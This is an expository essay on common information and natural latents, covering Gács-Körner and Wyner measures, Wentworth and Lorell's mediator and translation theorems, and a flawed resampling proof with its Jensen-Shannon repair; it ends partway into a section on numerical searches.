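Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a choice in which this reply is harder to make. Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays more whether or not P is true, and she can't change the past, so causal theory recommends it. But if her choice has causes that determine it, she is certain to lose $1 if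 she takes Bet 1 and to win $1 if she takes Bet 2. No self-knowledge short of certainty about her choice weakens this link. Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, draws a similar conclusion from deterministic twins, exact copies whose choices always match although neither affects the other.

A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* changed the robots' payoffs so that causal theory does worse than evidential theory. These robots do not mind being destroyed. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter destroys it, but would lose 90 through later illness if it survived. Abstaining is worth 0, and other robots always lose by smoking. With even odds of being on the hunter's list, smoking has an expected value of −40 under causal theory, which therefore recommends that smoke-lovers abstain. Evidential theory recommends smoking because smoking is proof of being a smoke-lover, and every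 smoke-lover that smokes gains 10. Another commenter defended the causal advice as correct for a robot that knows so little about itself. If the robot could notice that its own calculation favoured smoking, it would know that it was a smoke-lover, and both theories would recommend smoking.

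## What two observers have in common

The description of Newcomb's problem specifies the common cause of the act and the prediction. People who observe a real system have to work out what their observations have in common from the observations alone. The sensor readings from the two neighbouring houses, X₁ and X₂, have 0.32 bits of mutual information, but we can't tell from that number whether any variable carries exactly those 0.32 bits.

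In the 1970s, information theorists defined what two observers have in common in two ways. Peter Gács and János Körner (1973) looked for what both observers can work out separately, and Aaron Wyner (1975) looked for the simplest complete explanation of the correlation between their observations. The resulting quantities usually differ from each other and from the mutual information. Natural latents are the variables that satisfy both definitions, exactly or approximately.

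### What each observer can work out alone

*Gács-Körner Common Information*, part of the manual for the software package dit, uses a game to explain one measure of what observers have in common. The players know the joint distribution of their observations but cannot communicate. In each round, each player sees only their own observation and writes down a symbol. The symbols must always match, and the players want them to have as much entropy as possible. The highest entropy they can reach is the Gács-Körner common information.

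The solution comes from the support graph, which has a point for every value of X₁ and every value of X₂, and a line between any two values that can occur together. Values joined by a line must lead to the same symbol, since otherwise the players would sometimes disagree. The symbol must therefore be the same throughout each connected part of the graph. The best the players can do is write down the name of the part they are in, so the common information is the entropy of that name.

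Suppose the houses have better sensors with four readings: hard frost, light frost, cool and warm. One sensor may show hard frost when the other shows light frost, or cool when the other shows warm, but both always show correctly whether there is frost. The graph then has two separate parts. If half of all days are frosty, the residents share 1 bit of Gács-Körner information: whether there is frost.

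The graph shows which pairs of values are possible, but not how probable they are. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy of it, so that the players share 1 bit. If an independent fair bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, all four combinations become possible, so the graph has a single part and the Gács-Körner information falls from 1 bit to 0. The mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits. The Gács-Körner information would still fall to 0 if the copy were replaced one time in a billion, so this is a breakdown.

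The result is so extreme because the symbols must match every time. After the replacement, X₁ and X₂ still agree in 99.5% of rounds, so players who can accept an occasional mismatch can write down their own bits. But if they want to agree on a long record of 1,000 rounds, their two strings are identical with probability 0.7%. Gács and Körner proved that however the players pool many rounds, the number of bits per round on which they can agree with near certainty is still zero.

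Software that looks for common information in real data has to relax the definition somewhat. In *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to separate what two images share from what is unique to each. They report accurate estimates on images whose underlying factors, such as shape and colour, are known. The test pairs share some of these factors exactly, so their true common information is positive.

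### The simplest full explanation

Wyner considered the latents Λ that screen off X₁ from X₂ exactly and looked for the least information, I(Λ;X₁,X₂), that such a latent can have about the observations. This minimum is the Wyner common information. It is also the number of shared random bits per day that two separate machines would need, over a long run, to jointly imitate the two sensors' readings.

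*Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* (Braun, Jain and colleagues, 2016) describes a more recent use of Wyner's measure, as a lower bound on the logarithm of a matrix's nonnegative rank. If the matrix contains the joint probabilities of X₁ and X₂, this rank is the smallest number of values that an exact mediator can have. The bound holds because a mediator with k values carries at most log₂ k bits.

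When X₂ is a fair bit X₁ flipped with probability a, the best mediator is another fair bit. X₁ and X₂ each differ from it independently with probability b, where 2b(1 − b) = a. For the weather and a single sensor's reading, a is 0.1 and b is about 0.053. For the readings of two houses, a is 0.18 and b is exactly 0.1, so the weather is a best mediator.

| Pair of observations | Gács-Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
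|---|---|---|---|
| Fair bit and exact copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair bit and copy, replaced 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Fair bit and copy, replaced 10% of the time | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| Weather and one sensor's reading | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Readings of two houses' sensors | 0 | 0.320 | 0.742 |
| Readings of two four-level sensors | 1 | 1.531 | 1.873 |

The last row assumes that the two sensors agree on the severity of 90% of frosts, that they agree equally often about cool and warm days, and that the four readings are equally common.

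The two houses' readings share 0.320 bits of information, but the weather, which explains what they share, provides 0.742 bits about the two readings together. The second figure is larger because the weather is informative about one house's reading even when the other's is known, and that part of its information isn't shared.

The three measures always come in the same order:

Gács-Körner ≤ mutual information ≤ Wyner

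To prove the first inequality, let J be the best symbol in the game. J is a function of each observation, so the chain rule gives

I(X₁;X₂) = H(J) + I(X₁;X₂|J)

and the last term is never negative. For the second inequality, let Λ be any exact mediator. Then

I(X₁;X₂) ≤ I(X₁;X₂,Λ) = I(X₁;Λ) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = I(X₁;Λ) ≤ I(Λ;X₁,X₂)

The first of these proofs also shows that the Gács-Körner information equals the mutual information exactly when the observations are independent given J. J is then an exact mediator whose entropy equals the mutual information, so Wyner's measure has the same value. This would happen with the four-level sensors if they agreed only by chance both about the severity of a frost and about whether a frost-free day was cool or warm. All the dependence between their readings would then come from the presence or absence of frost.

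### The double Markov theorem

The Gács-Körner game requires each player to compute the shared symbol with certainty. A weaker requirement is that neither observation adds anything about a latent once the other is known:

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = 0 and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0

The latent may contain noise that neither observer can see, such as a private coin toss. It still can't carry more information about the two observations than J does, because by the double Markov theorem it is independent of both observations given J.

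The proof again uses the support graph. As in the proof of intersection, the two conditions make P(λ|x₁) equal to P(λ|x₂) for every pair (x₁, x₂) that can occur. The conditional distribution of Λ is therefore the same at both ends of each line in the graph, and so throughout each connected part. Once we know the connected part, Λ is independent of the exact observations.

If every combination of values is possible, the graph has one part and Λ is independent of the observations. This is the intersection rule, and the double Markov theorem extends it to distributions where some combinations have probability zero.

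The theorem fails under approximation in the same way intersection does. The two sensors that each misread the weather one day in a thousand nearly meet both conditions and have no Gács-Körner information, yet the weather carries 0.998 bits about their readings. This failure helps a theory of shared concepts, because it allows concepts that two observers nearly share even when they share nothing exactly.

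### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. It must screen off the observations from each other, and each observation alone must be enough to determine it. For two observations, the errors are

mediation error = I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

redundancy errors = H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂)

These are the deterministic redundancy errors. The stochastic ones, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂), are never larger, and they exclude noise that is only in the latent.

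A latent can easily meet one condition without the other. Any small patch of a picture of a bicycle's frame shows the frame's colour, so the colour is redundant, but it doesn't explain everything that two patches share. The full list of readings from one house is a perfect mediator between that house and its neighbour, because it leaves nothing more to learn about the first house, but it can't be reconstructed from the neighbour's readings.

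If a latent meets both conditions exactly, then Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1 for some functions f₁ and f₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. An exact natural latent exists if and only if the observations are independent within each connected part of the support graph. When one exists, the three measures of common information are equal. Wentworth and Lorell describe zero probabilities as "extremely load-bearing" in the exact case. The 1% replacement shows why, because removing the zeros also eliminates the exact latent.

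Approximate natural latents can appear when a process loses some information about its starting state much faster than the rest. Suppose a wasp is equally likely to be in either of two rooms with a closed door between them. An hour later, its position shows which room it started in but nothing else about where it started, so the room is an exact natural latent between the two positions. If the wasp instead has one chance in a thousand of changing rooms, the starting room has a redundancy error of only 0.0114 bits, but the two positions no longer have any Gács-Körner common information.

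Repeated readings can also make a latent approximately natural. With one reading per house, the weather has a mediation error of zero but a redundancy error of 0.469 bits for each house, so it is far from natural. If each sensor takes nine readings a day with independent errors, a resident can infer the weather from the majority of them, and the redundancy error falls to 0.0046 bits.

### A mediator determines whatever is redundant

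Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem concerns two latents over the same observations, a mediator Λ and a redundant latent Λ′. If mediation and redundancy are both exact, Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, the observations share all of Λ′, and everything they share must go through Λ.

They prove the theorem with diagrams, but for two observations the chain rule is enough. First, split the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ:

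H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁,Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁)

Then add X₂ to the mutual information and split it the other way:

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂)

The last step holds because nothing can provide more information about Λ′ than the uncertainty that remains about it. Together, the two lines give

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

The error in the conclusion is at most the sum of the errors in the premises. This is proportional degradation with a multiple of 1, and none of the rules for conditional independence gives a better bound.

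In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, records the median, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it mediates exactly between the two batches. The median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, is nearly redundant because it is usually the same in both batches, differing only if the bias is very close to one half. The second batch therefore leaves just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

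Wentworth and Lorell use the larger redundancy error for both batches, and the theorem then bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias at about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the inequality above lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. They leave this improvement as an exercise. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

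If a latent Λ is natural, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observations therefore determine each other. In the approximate case, the inequality limits how much uncertainty about either one remains given the other.

### Translation between two agents

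Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the world but make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that mediates between these observations, and Alice knows nothing else about Bob's latent. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be sure her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is natural.

One direction is the theorem about mediators, with Bob's latent as Λ and Alice's as Λ′. For the other direction, Bob might use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ always mediates between itself and X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob might also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant.

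Suppose Alice's latent is the weather, with nine readings per house. Her two redundancy errors add up to 0.0092 bits. If the houses have 0.01 bits of dependence given Bob's latent, then his latent leaves at most 0.0192 bits of uncertainty about Alice's weather. Someone who knew how the two latents correspond could infer her weather from his latent and be wrong on fewer than 1% of days. With one reading per house, the redundancy errors add up to 0.94 bits, so the theorem is consistent with Bob's latent revealing almost nothing about the weather, which has only 1 bit of entropy.

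The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob uses the complete record from one house as his latent, Alice can infer her latent, the weather, from it, but Bob can't reconstruct his record from the weather. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to translate between the observers' terms. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people could use words for natural latents, but point out that the speakers would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

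The derivation also works, almost unchanged, for individual strings of data, with Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a given string) in place of entropy. This version does not require variables in two separate minds to have a joint distribution, which some readers may doubt they have.

A more serious restriction is that Alice and Bob must divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, because whether a concept is natural depends on the division as well as on the world. Suppose both houses have an accurate thermometer and an accurate barometer. If each observation consists of the readings from one house, the air pressure is part of what the observations share, and a natural latent has to include it. If one observation consists of both thermometer readings and the other of both barometer readings, they share only the connection between temperature and pressure,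 and the exact pressure is no longer redundant.

The agents must also make exactly the same predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they have no robust version of that condition. A commenter on their work also pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors are far from determining. Such things have large redundancy errors, so the theorem guarantees little about translating them.

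Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to scientific theories. A scientist who wants a concept to survive the next theory can choose one that is natural over two parts of the world that the present theory predicts correctly. If the next theory explains all of the dependence between those parts, the old concept will be a function of the next theory's latents. This would account for temperature outlasting the theories in which it first appeared, provided that the later theories did explain all of the dependence.

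### The sum rule

How small can the errors of a latent be? A series of posts from 2026, which begins with *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents*, answers this with an identity for the stochastic redundancy errors. The chain rule gives the first error directly:

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(Λ;X₂)

For the second, write the information that Λ and X₁ together have about X₂ in two ways:

I(X₁;X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

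Solve this for I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and add the first equation. The term I(Λ;X₂) cancels, which leaves

I(Λ;X₁|X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

The total redundancy error equals the information in the latent beyond what the observations share, plus the mediation error. This holds for every latent and every pair of observations, whatever their distribution.

For single readings from the two houses, the weather carries 0.742 bits, the readings share 0.320 bits, and the mediation error is zero. The redundancy errors must therefore add up to 0.422 bits, or 0.211 for each house. No other exact mediator has a smaller total, because the weather already reaches the Wyner common information. In general, the total redundancy error of an exact mediator is at least

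Wyner common information − mutual information

so wherever these two measures differ, a latent that explains everything cannot be fully redundant.

### The Gaussian trade-off

The minimum is hard to calculate for most distributions, but *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* points out that it has an exact formula if the observations are jointly Gaussian. Let X₁ and X₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. Then

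mutual information = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

Wyner common information = ½ log₂( (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) )

The difference is log₂(1 + ρ). The best exact mediator is a standard normal variable Λ, with

Xᵢ = √ρ · Λ + √(1 − ρ) · Nᵢ

where N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal noise. By symmetry, Λ has a redundancy error of ½ log₂(1 + ρ) for each observation. For ρ = 0.5, that is 0.292 bits, more than the 0.208 bits that the observations share.

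This error grows as the observations become more alike, approaching half a bit as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 1 it drops to zero, because the observations are then identical and either one can serve as the latent. So if we require a full explanation, the result for identical Gaussian observations doesn't carry over to nearly identical ones.

Allowing some mediation error helps a lot. Let the noise terms N₁ and N₂ have a correlation r, and reduce the weight of Λ so that the total correlation is still ρ. The dependence that remains given Λ is −½ log₂(1 − r²), and the sum rule gives a redundancy error for each observation of

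½ log₂( (1 + ρ)/(1 + r) )

It follows from a theorem of Sula and Gastpar that no latent does better. At any given mediation error, the larger of the two redundancy errors is at least this big. For ρ = 0.9, where the observations share 1.198 bits, the trade-off is:

| Mediation error (bits) | Smallest redundancy error per observation (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.01 | 0.383 |
| 0.05 | 0.297 |
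| 0.1 | 0.241 |
| 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 |
| 1.198 | 0 |

The first small allowance helps most. Leaving 0.05 bits unexplained, about 4% of the information the observations share, reduces the redundancy error by more than a third. In the last row, the redundancy error is zero because the latent is empty.

The largest of the three errors is smallest when the latent makes all three equal, which happens at r = ρ/(1 + ρ). Each error is then 0.183 bits for ρ = 0.9 and approaches ½ log₂(4/3), or 0.208 bits, as ρ approaches 1. A theorem that requires all errors to be below 0.1 bits therefore does not apply to two Gaussian observations with a correlation of 0.9 or 0.999.

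### Whether the half-bit is general

*Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* acknowledges that the world is not even approximately jointly Gaussian, so it matters how much of this carries over to other distributions. The half-bit does not carry over to a uniformly random bit and its imperfect copy. If the copy is replaced 1% of the time, the best exact mediator has redundancy errors of 0.020 bits. These errors vanish as replacements become rarer, but more slowly than the replacement rate, so the result degrades faster than proportionally without breaking down.

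Unlike a bit, a Gaussian observation has finer and finer digits. However precise the two observations are, one alone determines some digit only roughly, and both together would determine it slightly better. A latent that explains everything has to include these digits.

Carol's coin behaves the same way. After the first 1,000 flips, another 1,000 roughly halve the variance of the estimated bias, and halving the variance of a normal variable removes half a bit of uncertainty. The bias therefore has a stochastic redundancy error of about half a bit for each batch, and longer batches don't reduce it. The median has a small redundancy error, but it leaves unexplained about 2.9 of the 3.9 bits that the batches share. Neither the bias nor the median is within a small fraction of a bit of being natural.

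This qualifies Wentworth and Lorell's example of the die, whose bias they expect to be an approximate natural latent between the first 500 rolls and the second 500. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, so the redundancy error is about 2.5 bits for each half. More rolls do not reduce this error, so they do not improve a bound stated in bits. Calling the latent approximate is still fair in a relative sense, because the information that the halves share keeps growing with the number of rolls.

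### Concepts with several features

Most concepts combine several features, and observers may agree about some of them much better than about others. For Gaussian observations with many dimensions, a technique called canonical correlation analysis re-expresses each observation as a list of features, so that each feature of one is correlated with only one feature of the other. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* describes the best latent for a given mediation error. It reduces every strong correlation to a common level r and omits every feature whose correlation is already at or below r. The level is the solution of

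mediation error = Σ −½ log₂(1 − min(ρᵢ, r)²)

where ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair of features.

Suppose the two observers' features have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If they accept less than 0.20 bits of mediation error, their best shared concept includes all three. Between 0.20 and 0.71 bits, it includes the first two, and between 0.71 and 1.59 bits, only the first. Above 1.59 bits, it is empty.

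The post combines this with the observation that correlations weaken with distance, and predicts that as observers get farther apart, the concepts they share will lose features one at a time instead of blurring gradually. The loss is less abrupt than the list of features suggests, as with the Gaussian information bottleneck.

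## Theorems about shared concepts that failed under approximation

The translation theorem for natural latents assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about what they both observe, which real agents never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which Wentworth posted in June 2024, gives a counterexample to a desirable extension of the theorem to agents who nearly agree. The extension would say that if the KL divergence between their predictions is at most ε, their natural latents carry the same information, up to a difference proportional to ε.

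### A channel that may or may not work

A channel takes in a random million-bit string, X₁, and outputs another million-bit string, X₂. The output is either an exact copy of the input or unrelated noise. Alice is nearly certain that it copies, and Bob is nearly certain that it produces noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

Alice expects the two strings to match, and gives each matching pair a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Bob's probability for the same pair comes almost entirely from his slight belief in copying, so it is 2⁵⁰ times smaller. The KL divergence from Alice's distribution to Bob's is the average log-ratio, about 50 bits. Bob expects two different strings, and Alice gives each such pair a probability 2⁵⁰ times smaller than he does, so the divergence from Bob's distribution to Alice's is also about 50 bits.

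Each of them has an almost perfect natural latent. Alice can use X₁, which mediates exactly and which the first observation determines. The second observation determines it too unless the channel produces noise, so the remaining redundancy error is about

2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000009 bits

Bob can use an empty latent. Its redundancy errors are zero, and its mediation error is the mutual information he expects between the strings, which is again about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits. But Alice's latent carries a million bits about the observations, while Bob's carries none.

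If the strings have N bits and the other hypothesis has probability 2⁻ᵏ, the divergence is about k bits. The latents have errors of about N/2ᵏ bits, but their information differs by N bits. If k is 100 and N is 2⁵⁰, the errors are below a trillionth of a bit, while the latents differ by a quadrillion bits. The gap can therefore grow exponentially with the divergence, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

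### How large 50 bits is

Fifty bits is only 0.005% of a million, but it is a huge disagreement by any other standard. Bob considers the outcomes Alice typically expects a quadrillion times less probable than she does. The total variation distance between their predictions is almost 1, the maximum. If the channel always works the same way, a single use would resolve their disagreement, because seeing the strings match would move Bob's odds on copying from 2⁻⁵⁰ to about 2^(999,950). So the example refutes the proportional bound, but its agents don't nearly agree in any ordinary sense.

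The average information in two natural latents can differ greatly even when the agents' predictions are close on every common scale. Suppose both observations are blank unless a flag is on, in which case they contain the same string of a billion random bits. Bob thinks the flag comes on one time in a million, and Alice thinks one time in a trillion. The total variation distance between their predictions is about one in a million, and the KL divergence is below 0.00002 bits in both directions. For Alice, an empty latent is natural to within about 0.001 bits. For Bob, the shared observation is an exact natural latent that carries 1,000 bits on average. This is less alarming than it sounds, since even Bob expects the two latents to differ only one time in a million.

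### Another metric, another latent, or a jump

Wentworth's post considers replacing KL divergence with a stricter notion of closeness, but Wentworth is reluctant because the theory is meant to connect with information theory and thermodynamics, where KL divergence is standard. A commenter proposed counting two distributions as close if they lead to similar policies. This criterion would separate Alice from Bob whenever anything depended on the channel, but in the flag example it would do so only if the stakes in the rare case were enormous.

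The post's second suggestion is to keep KL divergence and change the latent. For each observation Xᵢ, an agent draws a replacement from its own distribution for Xᵢ given all the other observations, and the list of replacements is the latent. Alice's replacements nearly always copy the actual strings, while Bob's are nearly always fresh noise, so the information still differs between them by about a million bits. But the two agents agree much more closely on what any particular value of the latent would mean.

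The chain rule shows why. Let P and Q be the two agents' distributions. Drawing one replacement adds at most D(P‖Q) to the divergence between them, so with n observations, the divergence over observations and latent together is at most n + 1 times D(P‖Q). Some of that total concerns which latent values will occur. The rest is the average divergence between their beliefs about the observations once they know the latent's value λ, so

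E[ D( P(x|λ) ‖ Q(x|λ) ) ] ≤ (n + 1) · D(P‖Q)

For the channel, the limit is 150 bits, and the actual figure is about 100, according to the post. The degradation is proportional, although the multiple grows with the number of observations. The result also addresses a weaker question than the original one, because it allows Alice and Bob to disagree about how much they will learn from their latents.

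A third option is to drop the comparison and ask whether each agent's latent is natural under the true distribution of the environment. The existing theorem implies that two such latents determine each other. But the agents cannot observe that distribution, so they have to judge naturality from their own distributions.

Several commenters doubted that there was a problem to solve. One imagined a new paper that decides between two rival theories of neural activity. A researcher might read only the abstract and switch theories, which would also change the concepts they use to describe the brain. On this view, the size of an update has no fixed relation to the size of the system it concerns, so concepts should sometimes change abruptly. Another commenter compared this to a phase change and hoped only that such points would be rare.

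People with two incompatible hypotheses do not usually blend them into one set of concepts. They keep a set for each and a probability for which set applies. If Alice and Bob did this for the channel, they would have the same two hypotheses and the same two latents, and would differ only in the probability. But they would have to recognise that their predictions are a mixture, and testing a latent's errors under the mixture will not reveal this. The redundancy error of a latent under a mixture is at least the weighted average of its errors under the components, so a component with weight α can have an error as large as 1/α times the total. For Alice's latent, that allows an error of a million bits if the channel produces noise, and X₁ has a million bits in that case.

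### Latents that contain noise

The second failure arose from the difference between deterministic redundancy errors, H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), and stochastic ones, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂). If the latent includes a coin toss independent of X₁ and X₂, the toss adds to the deterministic errors but not to the stochastic ones.

This matters for translation because two stochastic natural latents need not determine each other, since each may contain randomness of its own. Deterministic latents give a cleaner theorem, but stochastic ones are easier to look for in data because one only needs to find three variables, each of which screens off the other two from each other.

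If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, so does an exact deterministic one. By the double Markov theorem, the label of the connected component of the support graph is such a latent. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that an approximate stochastic natural latent likewise implies an approximate deterministic one, with errors larger by at most a fixed multiple, and in 2025 they offered a prize for a proof. *$500 Bounty Problem* gives an example much like Carol's coin, in which a label giving the coin's bias is roughly a stochastic natural latent between two batches of 200 tosses. The label's first bit, which gives whether the bias is above or below one half, is meant to be the deterministic latent. It is easy to guess from either batch but, like Carol's median, it is a poor mediator.

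### The resampling theorem

In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published what they took to be the missing step, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Start with a latent Λ whose two stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε. Look only at X₂, and draw a new latent Λ′ from P(λ|x₂). By construction, X₂ now screens off X₁ from Λ′ exactly. The theorem stated that X₁ still nearly screens off X₂ from Λ′:

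I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) ≤ 9ε

provided that every combination of values has positive probability.

The idea is plausible because, if both observations contain the same information about Λ, a guess at Λ made from one should be about as predictable from the other. With single readings from the two neighbouring houses, the weather has a stochastic redundancy error of 0.211 bits for each. Resampling the weather from the second reading gives errors of 0 and 0.333 bits, far below the theorem's limit of 1.9 bits.

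The proof had three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a blank most of the time, keeping its value with probability z. This multiplies all the errors by z, so any violation of the bound would also appear among arbitrarily small errors. It is then enough to prove the bound for those.
2. When errors are very small, KL divergence in nats is about 2Σ(√P − √Q)², twice the squared Hellinger distance.
3. Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality. Three steps, each of length at most √(ε/2), lead from one end of the desired comparison to the other. The total length is at most 3√(ε/2), and doubling its square gives 9ε.

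### The step that fails

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen worked through the argument to improve the constant. They report finding, after about 20 hours, that the second step was invalid.

The approximation comes from a Taylor expansion in δ = √P − √Q, which is accurate when δ is small compared with √P. The blanking in the first step makes δ small, but it shrinks √P by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

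Suppose there are two outcomes, and the first has probability 0.4z under P and 0.0001z under Q. For small z, the KL divergence is 2.92z nats, while the approximation gives 0.77z. Making z smaller shrinks both numbers in proportion, so the relative error stays the same. If z is fixed and Q's probability for the first outcome falls further, the true divergence grows without limit, but the approximation never exceeds 0.8z.

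Wentworth at first replied that the neglected third-order term still vanishes because it is multiplied by P. It does, but the second-order term vanishes at the same rate, so the third-order term never becomes negligible relative to it.

Harwood and Gillen also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, with a ratio above 10 where the theorem allowed 9. Further work with Lorell produced examples with arbitrarily large ratios. Some used probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, and the search needed arbitrary-precision software. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar violations in their numerical tests and attributed them to rounding errors.

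### A simple counterexample

In a small example of the mechanism, the first house's reading is "cold" on half of all days and "mild" on the rest. When the first reading is "cold", the second house's reading is always "cold" too. When the first is "mild", the second is nearly always "mild" but very occasionally "cold". The latent is 0 whenever the first reading is "mild", and a fair coin toss between 0 and 1 whenever it is "cold".

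The first reading determines everything about the latent except the coin toss, so one redundancy error is zero. The other error is ε in the table. The last columns show the results of resampling the latent from the second reading.

| Wrong readings on mild days | ε (bits) | Error after resampling (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 5.2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000005 | 0.0000051 | 10.2 |
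| 1 in a billion | 0.0000000005 | 0.0000000076 | 15.2 |

Some combinations in the example have probability zero, which the theorem excludes. Replacing those zeros with small enough positive probabilities makes the change in these numbers as small as we like. The ratio exceeds 9 only when the probability of a wrong reading is below about 1 in 200,000, which helps explain why an ordinary numerical search could miss the problem.

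On a day with a wrong reading, the original latent is always 0, but the resampled latent is 1 half the time because it is drawn given only the reading "cold". A 1 is very improbable given that the first house reads "mild", and an outcome's contribution to KL divergence grows without limit as the probability assigned to it approaches zero. A commenter on Lorell's later proof suggested this as the general reason for the failure. The theorem's premises average over the original distribution, which gives such outcomes little or no weight, while its conclusion averages over the resampled distribution, which can give them much more.

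In the table, the final error still goes to zero, so this version degrades faster than in proportion to ε but does not break down. With longer observations, it can break down. Suppose every "cold" reading comes with a string of 1,000 random bits, the same in both houses when both read "cold", and the latent is that string half the time and blank otherwise. With one wrong reading in a thousand mild days, ε is still 0.0005 bits, but the error after resampling is 0.25 bits, about 500 times as large. If the strings get longer in proportion as wrong readings get rarer, ε goes to zero while the final error stays near 0.25 bits.

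These latents are poor mediators, which the theorem allowed because it assumed only redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's numerical tests had suggested that the error after resampling would never exceed the sum of the three original errors, including the mediation error. In one of Harwood and Gillen's examples, the error is 3.4 times that sum.

### What depended on it

The main result that failed was the proof of the conjecture about stochastic and deterministic latents. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented that proof in 2025 and predicted that it would be "foundational for basically all" later work on natural latents.

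The first half of the argument used resampling to turn any stochastic natural latent into one with a redundancy error of exactly zero and other errors of at most 9ε. The second half started from a latent with one redundancy error at zero, where none of the other errors could be reduced without increasing another. According to the argument, if two values of this latent were compatible with the same value of X₂, they implied the same distribution for X₁, so merging them increased none of the errors. Once all such values were merged, X₂ determined the latent. Without the resampling theorem, there was no guarantee that a suitable starting latent with small errors existed.

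The theorem that a mediator determines whatever is redundant did not depend on the withdrawn proof. Neither Wentworth and Lorell's diagrammatic proof of it nor the shorter chain-rule proof uses resampling or approximates a KL divergence. The translation theorem did not depend on the withdrawn proof either. Both theorems require deterministic redundancy. The conjecture would have let them apply more widely by guaranteeing a deterministic latent wherever someone had found a good enough stochastic one, and that guarantee was lost for a time.

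### Repair with a different divergence

On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a corrected theorem, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. Suppose that a latent's errors, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, are ε₁ and ε₂ for redundancy and ε₃ for mediation, where ε₁ is the error in treating X₁ as screening off X₂ from the latent. After resampling from X₁, the first error is zero and the other two are at most

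(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)²

If all three errors start at 0.01, both limits are 0.09. This is the same factor of 9 as before, but this time mediation also holds approximately.

The proof needs no approximation because the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence is a metric, so the triangle inequality applies directly. The third step of the original proof was sound for the same reason, and gives a factor of 9 for errors measured by squared Hellinger distance.

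In the two-house example, resampling multiplies the Jensen-Shannon error by about 1.8, no matter how rare the wrong readings are or how long the strings are. Lorell's theorem gives an upper bound of 4 on this factor. The Jensen-Shannon penalty for a surprising outcome is capped, so rare outcomes cannot dominate the error.

That is also the objection to Jensen-Shannon divergence, because it barely registers failures like the rare flag. Lorell was unsure whether to move the whole theory to the new measure and wanted a better reason than that the proof works. A commenter defended KL divergence because it measures how much worse a mind predicts and compresses the world with the wrong model, and this loss should push minds towards some concepts and away from others. The mediator theorem is also stated in entropies, and a small Jensen-Shannon error does not guarantee that those entropies are small.

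### The search for a worst case

Harwood and Gillen tested the original conjecture numerically, using KL divergence. For a given pair of observations, they computed the smallest total of the three errors that any stochastic latent can achieve and the smallest total that any deterministic latent can achieve. They then looked for the largest ratio of the second total to the first.

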